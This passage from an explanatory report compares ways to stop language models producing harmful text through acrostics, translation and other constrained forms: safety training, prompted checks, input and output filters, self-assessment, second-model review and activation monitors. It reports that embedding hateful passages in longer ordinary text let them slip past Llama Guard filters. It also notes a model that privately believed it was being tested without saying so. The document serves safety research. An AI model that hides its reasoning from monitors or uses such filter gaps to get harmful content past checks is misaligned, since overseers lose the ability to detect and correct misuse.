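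Wang and colleagues deliberately trained the models to flatter and then measured how much flattery the models had avoided learning. They did not make a normal assistant less sycophantic, which is an important limit on what the experiment shows about ordinary chatbots. Still, the plain requests are closer to most constrained writing, since people seldom express praise or disappointment when they ask for an acrostic. For those requests, a model seems to need some recognition of harm as well as independence from the user.

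### What each method has to detect

The methods check for different things at different times, which affects where they are likely to work. The last column is a prediction, because no study has compared them on the same constrained writing tasks.

| Training | What something must detect | When | Likely best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARC | Harm, in the model's activations | At the end of the request and early in the answer | Openly harmful topics in an unusual form |
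| Safe completion | Harm, in a finished answer, using a separate scorer | After each practice answer | Word lists and other tasks with a harmless solution |
| Reasoning first | Harm, in the request, described in words | Before the answer | Cases that depend on purpose or policy |
| Less sycophancy | Nothing about harm | During training on flattering answers | Requests that add social pressure |

The timing of a harm check affects whether it can detect an insult spelled out in an acrostic. If the user asks for a fourteen-line acrostic that spells a stated insult, a reasoning model can assess the insult before writing. If the insult emerges over a longer game in which the user chooses one line at a time, the opening request may contain nothing to assess, and HARC's 32-token average would cover only the first few lines. A scorer that reads the finished poem could detect the insult, but only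 if its instructions include checking the first letter of each line.

The scorer in safe-completion training is also unavailable after training ends, so the model then has to identify for itself which answers would have scored poorly. During training, the scorer can assess an acrostic without a reference answer, so the developer doesn't have to write a good response for each form. But if the training requests include no acrostics, good behaviour on them still depends on how well the model generalises from other tasks.

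## What do checks at the time of use add?

Developers can also check requests and answers while people are using a model. Some checks only change the prompt, while others need a separate filter, a second model or access to the model's internal activity.

### Asking the model to check first

Chu and colleagues tested the check that is easiest to add, an extra instruction in the prompt. Six older models translated the 94 passages in the hate category under three prompts. The normal prompt contained only the task, the second added an instruction not to check the passage for safety, and the third added an instruction to check it before starting. Human annotators decided which answers were harmful.

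The harmful response rate with the check was below 0.05 for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, so each gave at most 4 harmful answers out of 94. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 1.0 to 0.277. Telling a model to skip the check made little difference, except for GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 0.234. GPT-4 Turbo may therefore do some checking by default that an instruction can turn off.

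In over 93.5% of cases, each model acted consistently with its verdict, refusing passages it had called harmful and translating those it had called harmless. Chu and colleagues infer that models can tell harmful content from harmless but do not always use this ability. The second claim is well supported, since the passages stayed the same and only the prompt changed. The first is less certain because all 94 passages were harmful. A model that had become more likely to call any passage harmful would have done just as well, and only a matching set of harmless passages could rule this out.

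GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26 remaining harmful answers also suggest a limit to the ability. If the match rate covers the same 94 passages, there were at most six mismatches, so in at least 20 of those cases the model checked the passage and wrongly judged it acceptable before answering.

Unlike the normal prompt, the prompt with the check also told models to think step by step, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. A newer reasoning model might gain less because it already reasons before answering. In the main test, the models were least likely to produce harmful text from hateful passages, so hate may be unusually easy for them to recognise. With violent passages, a model might notice the violence and correctly conclude that its developer allows the translation.

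*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* also recommends simple prompted checks for models that lack "metacognitive coherence", roughly a match between what a model judges harmful and what it agrees to do. But a prompt cannot guarantee that match. When In and colleagues told the small reasoning model to consider harm first, it still wrote the sexist email.

### Screening the request with a filter

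Chu and colleagues also placed four filters in front of nine models, again using the task of translating the hate passages. Three filters were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the fourth was OpenAI's Moderation API. Each filter read the request, and the model translated whatever the filter let through. The table shows the highest harmful response rate among the nine models.

| Filter | Passage alone | Passage in longer ordinary text | Longer text, screened in segments |
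|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.936 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0.787 | 0.032 |
| Moderation API | 0 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

A passage counts only if the filter missed it and the model then translated it, so each filter missed at least the share shown. Llama Guard 2 missed at least 92 of the 94 passages when they came with longer ordinary text. When a filter gives one verdict on a whole document, the ordinary text may outweigh the harmful part. Screening the text in segments restored most of Llama Guard 3's protection but left larger gaps in the two earlier versions.

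Detection fell much less for the Moderation API than for the other filters. The paper's introduction reports a drop of at least 0.25 for all four filters, which does not match its results for the API. The API's perfect score on the passages alone means little, though, because the researchers had used the same API to select them.

Screening in segments gives a filter more chances to be wrong about a harmless document. If it wrongly flags each harmless segment with probability f, and its errors are independent, then for n segments:

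- P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the false alarm rate per segment, f, is 1%, a harmless document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of a false alarm. Segments can also lose their context. A historian's essay might introduce a hateful pamphlet in one segment and quote it in the next, where the quotation would look like the historian's own opinion. Chu and colleagues did not report how often the filters blocked harmless documents, so we do not know how much these problems would matter in practice.

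### Screening the answer too

A filter on the request suits translation, because any harm is already in the passage to be translated. It is little help when the request is for two sentences containing "neighbour", "ladder" and "window". If the model responds with advice on burglary, only a check on the answer can catch it.

Checking both the request and the answer also helps with translation when a filter handles one language better than the other. A filter that handles Amharic badly may still recognise a threat in the English original. For acrostics, a program could extract the first letter of each line and give these letters to the filter along with the poem. The filter should check the request and the answer together, because "I know which bus you take" reads the same whether the user received the message or plans to send it.

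Anthropic has the model do this kind of check itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's answers. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

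With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude any harm that both missed.

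Self-assessment seems well suited to constrained writing, although the published results do not single out such tasks. The model can judge a finished poem without writing its verdict in verse, and it can detect an insult spelled out over a whole conversation. But because the assessment comes after the answer, by itself it can help people find misuse but cannot prevent that answer. The model may also repeat its mistakes when checking. If it has not learned an obscure slur, for example, it will probably miss the slur both times.

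### A second model with an open brief

A second model can check for problems that fell outside the first model's task. Shin tested this on the radiology descriptions, where a narrow request for a work-up of a lung nodule led models to leave out more dangerous findings. GPT-4o-mini wrote reports on 24 scenarios and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report and the original description, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it caught the omission in all 24 cases.

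On 24 matched cases with no dangerous finding, the second model raised three false alerts by the main scoring rule and four by a stricter one, so it was not simply raising an alarm every time. None of the three contained an invented urgent finding. One flagged the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and the other two flagged the report for leaving out reassuring details.

The second model was also stronger, so the open brief may not explain the whole result. It probably explains most of it, because GPT-4o-mini itself almost always mentioned these findings when asked for everything significant. The sample is also small. A reviewer that misses 12% of findings would still have about a 5% chance of catching 24 in a row, and three false alerts in 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 32%.

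The test concerned missing information, not harmful writing, so it is more a reason to try a similar design for constrained writing than evidence that the design would work there. A reviewer that checks only whether an acrostic spells ANNA will repeat the narrow focus of the task. It would be better to ask the reviewer what a careful reader might object to in the lines, the initials or the two together. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and still left out the dangerous findings, so more reasoning about the assigned task may be a poor substitute for giving a reviewer separate instructions.

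### Giving every format a way to decline

Some failures may require a change to the answer format. If software allows only the letters A to D, a model that would otherwise decline 70% of the time has to pick one every time. Adding E for "I decline to answer" lets the model refuse, provided it treats E as equivalent to declining in prose.

For a translation returned as JSON, a developer could add a "status" field, with the values "complete", "partial" and "declined", and another field for the reason. The position of the status field matters because models write from left to right. If it comes before the translation, the model has to choose a status before translating. Putting it afterward lets the model report a problem that emerges only during translation. A developer could include a status field in both places and have the software withhold the translation if either value is "declined".

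An explicit status would also make refusals easier to count. HaloGuard's keyword check missed the Swahili refusal, but a "declined" value looks the same in every language. A "partial" value could stop a softened translation from passing as a faithful one, if the model reports it honestly.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether such options restore refusals. Indirect evidence from Shin's study is mildly encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the dangerous finding far more often when the questions allowed a longer answer, but the OpenAI models did not, so allowing longer answers is not always enough. An easy way to decline could also increase over-refusal, so a test should include harmless requests in the same format.

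Most acrostic tasks need no special option for refusing, since a model can just reply in prose. But the scoring program should record such a reply as a refusal, not as a failed acrostic.

### Monitoring internal activity

A check can also read the model's activations instead of its words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly wants such monitors because, as models improve, more of their thinking may happen without appearing in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss a judgment that the model never wrote down.

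*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method that turns activations into text. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

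Suppose the cinema chatbot's activation for a request is (4, 3). If the description is "the user wants to know who the murderer is" and the second copy rebuilds (3.8, 3.1) from it, the rebuilt activation is about 0.2 away from the original. If the description is "the user is asking about popcorn" and the second copy rebuilds (1, 0), the distance is about 4.2. Training therefore favours the first description.

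This reward does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. A similar description taken while a model writes an acrostic might show that it had recognized an insult, but this would be a new use of the method.

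Lindsey writes that as written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of internal activity. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques as new, and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Simpler monitors measure activations along a single direction, which takes very little compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, projecting one token's activation onto a direction takes 4,096 multiplications, while running the model takes roughly 8 billion per token. Writing a description of each activation takes far more compute than projecting it, because it means running another copy of the model. Changing the writing task shifts the activations, so a single-direction monitor with a threshold set on ordinary prose could miss harm in verse or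 flag verse constantly. Developers would need to calibrate the threshold on harmless examples of each form.

### What should happen after a flag?

A filter that catches all harmful text can still be bad at recognising misuse. Suppose a service receives 100,000 translation requests, of which 2,000 contain harmful text. Of those 2,000, 100 come from people who would misuse the translation, and the rest come from moderators, historians, victims and others with good reasons. If the filter flags all 2,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 98,000, it produces 2,980 flags. Blocking every flagged request would stop all 100 misuses but also refuse 2,880 legitimate requests.

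This service would get a perfect score on the filter tests that Chu and colleagues ran, but a developer who follows OpenAI's rule on transforming user-supplied text would have to count much of its blocking as errors.

It would usually be better for a flag to trigger a closer look. In the example, about 3% of requests would go to a second model that reads the whole conversation and applies the policy. If that review costs as much as a translation and the first filter costs a twentieth as much, the two together add about 8% to the bill, compared with 100% for reviewing every request. The review might end in a full translation, a translation with a warning or a refusal. For text as dangerous as weapon instructions, the service could withhold the answer until the review is complete.

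Checks can also make up for some gaps in training. If a model writes something harmful in response to 2% of harmful requests and a check misses 10% of those answers, harmful answers get through for only 0.2% of harmful requests, provided the two fail independently. Often they don't fail independently, because a subtle insult is hard for both to detect. A separately trained checker should repeat fewer of the model's mistakes than the model would if it reviewed its own answers, though some of the same cases will still be difficult for it.

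A developer can change a filter or a format without retraining the model, which is useful when users discover a form that nobody anticipated. Answers that a check catches can then become training examples for that form. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has already helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But external checks protect only the services that run them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out, so training matters more for those models.
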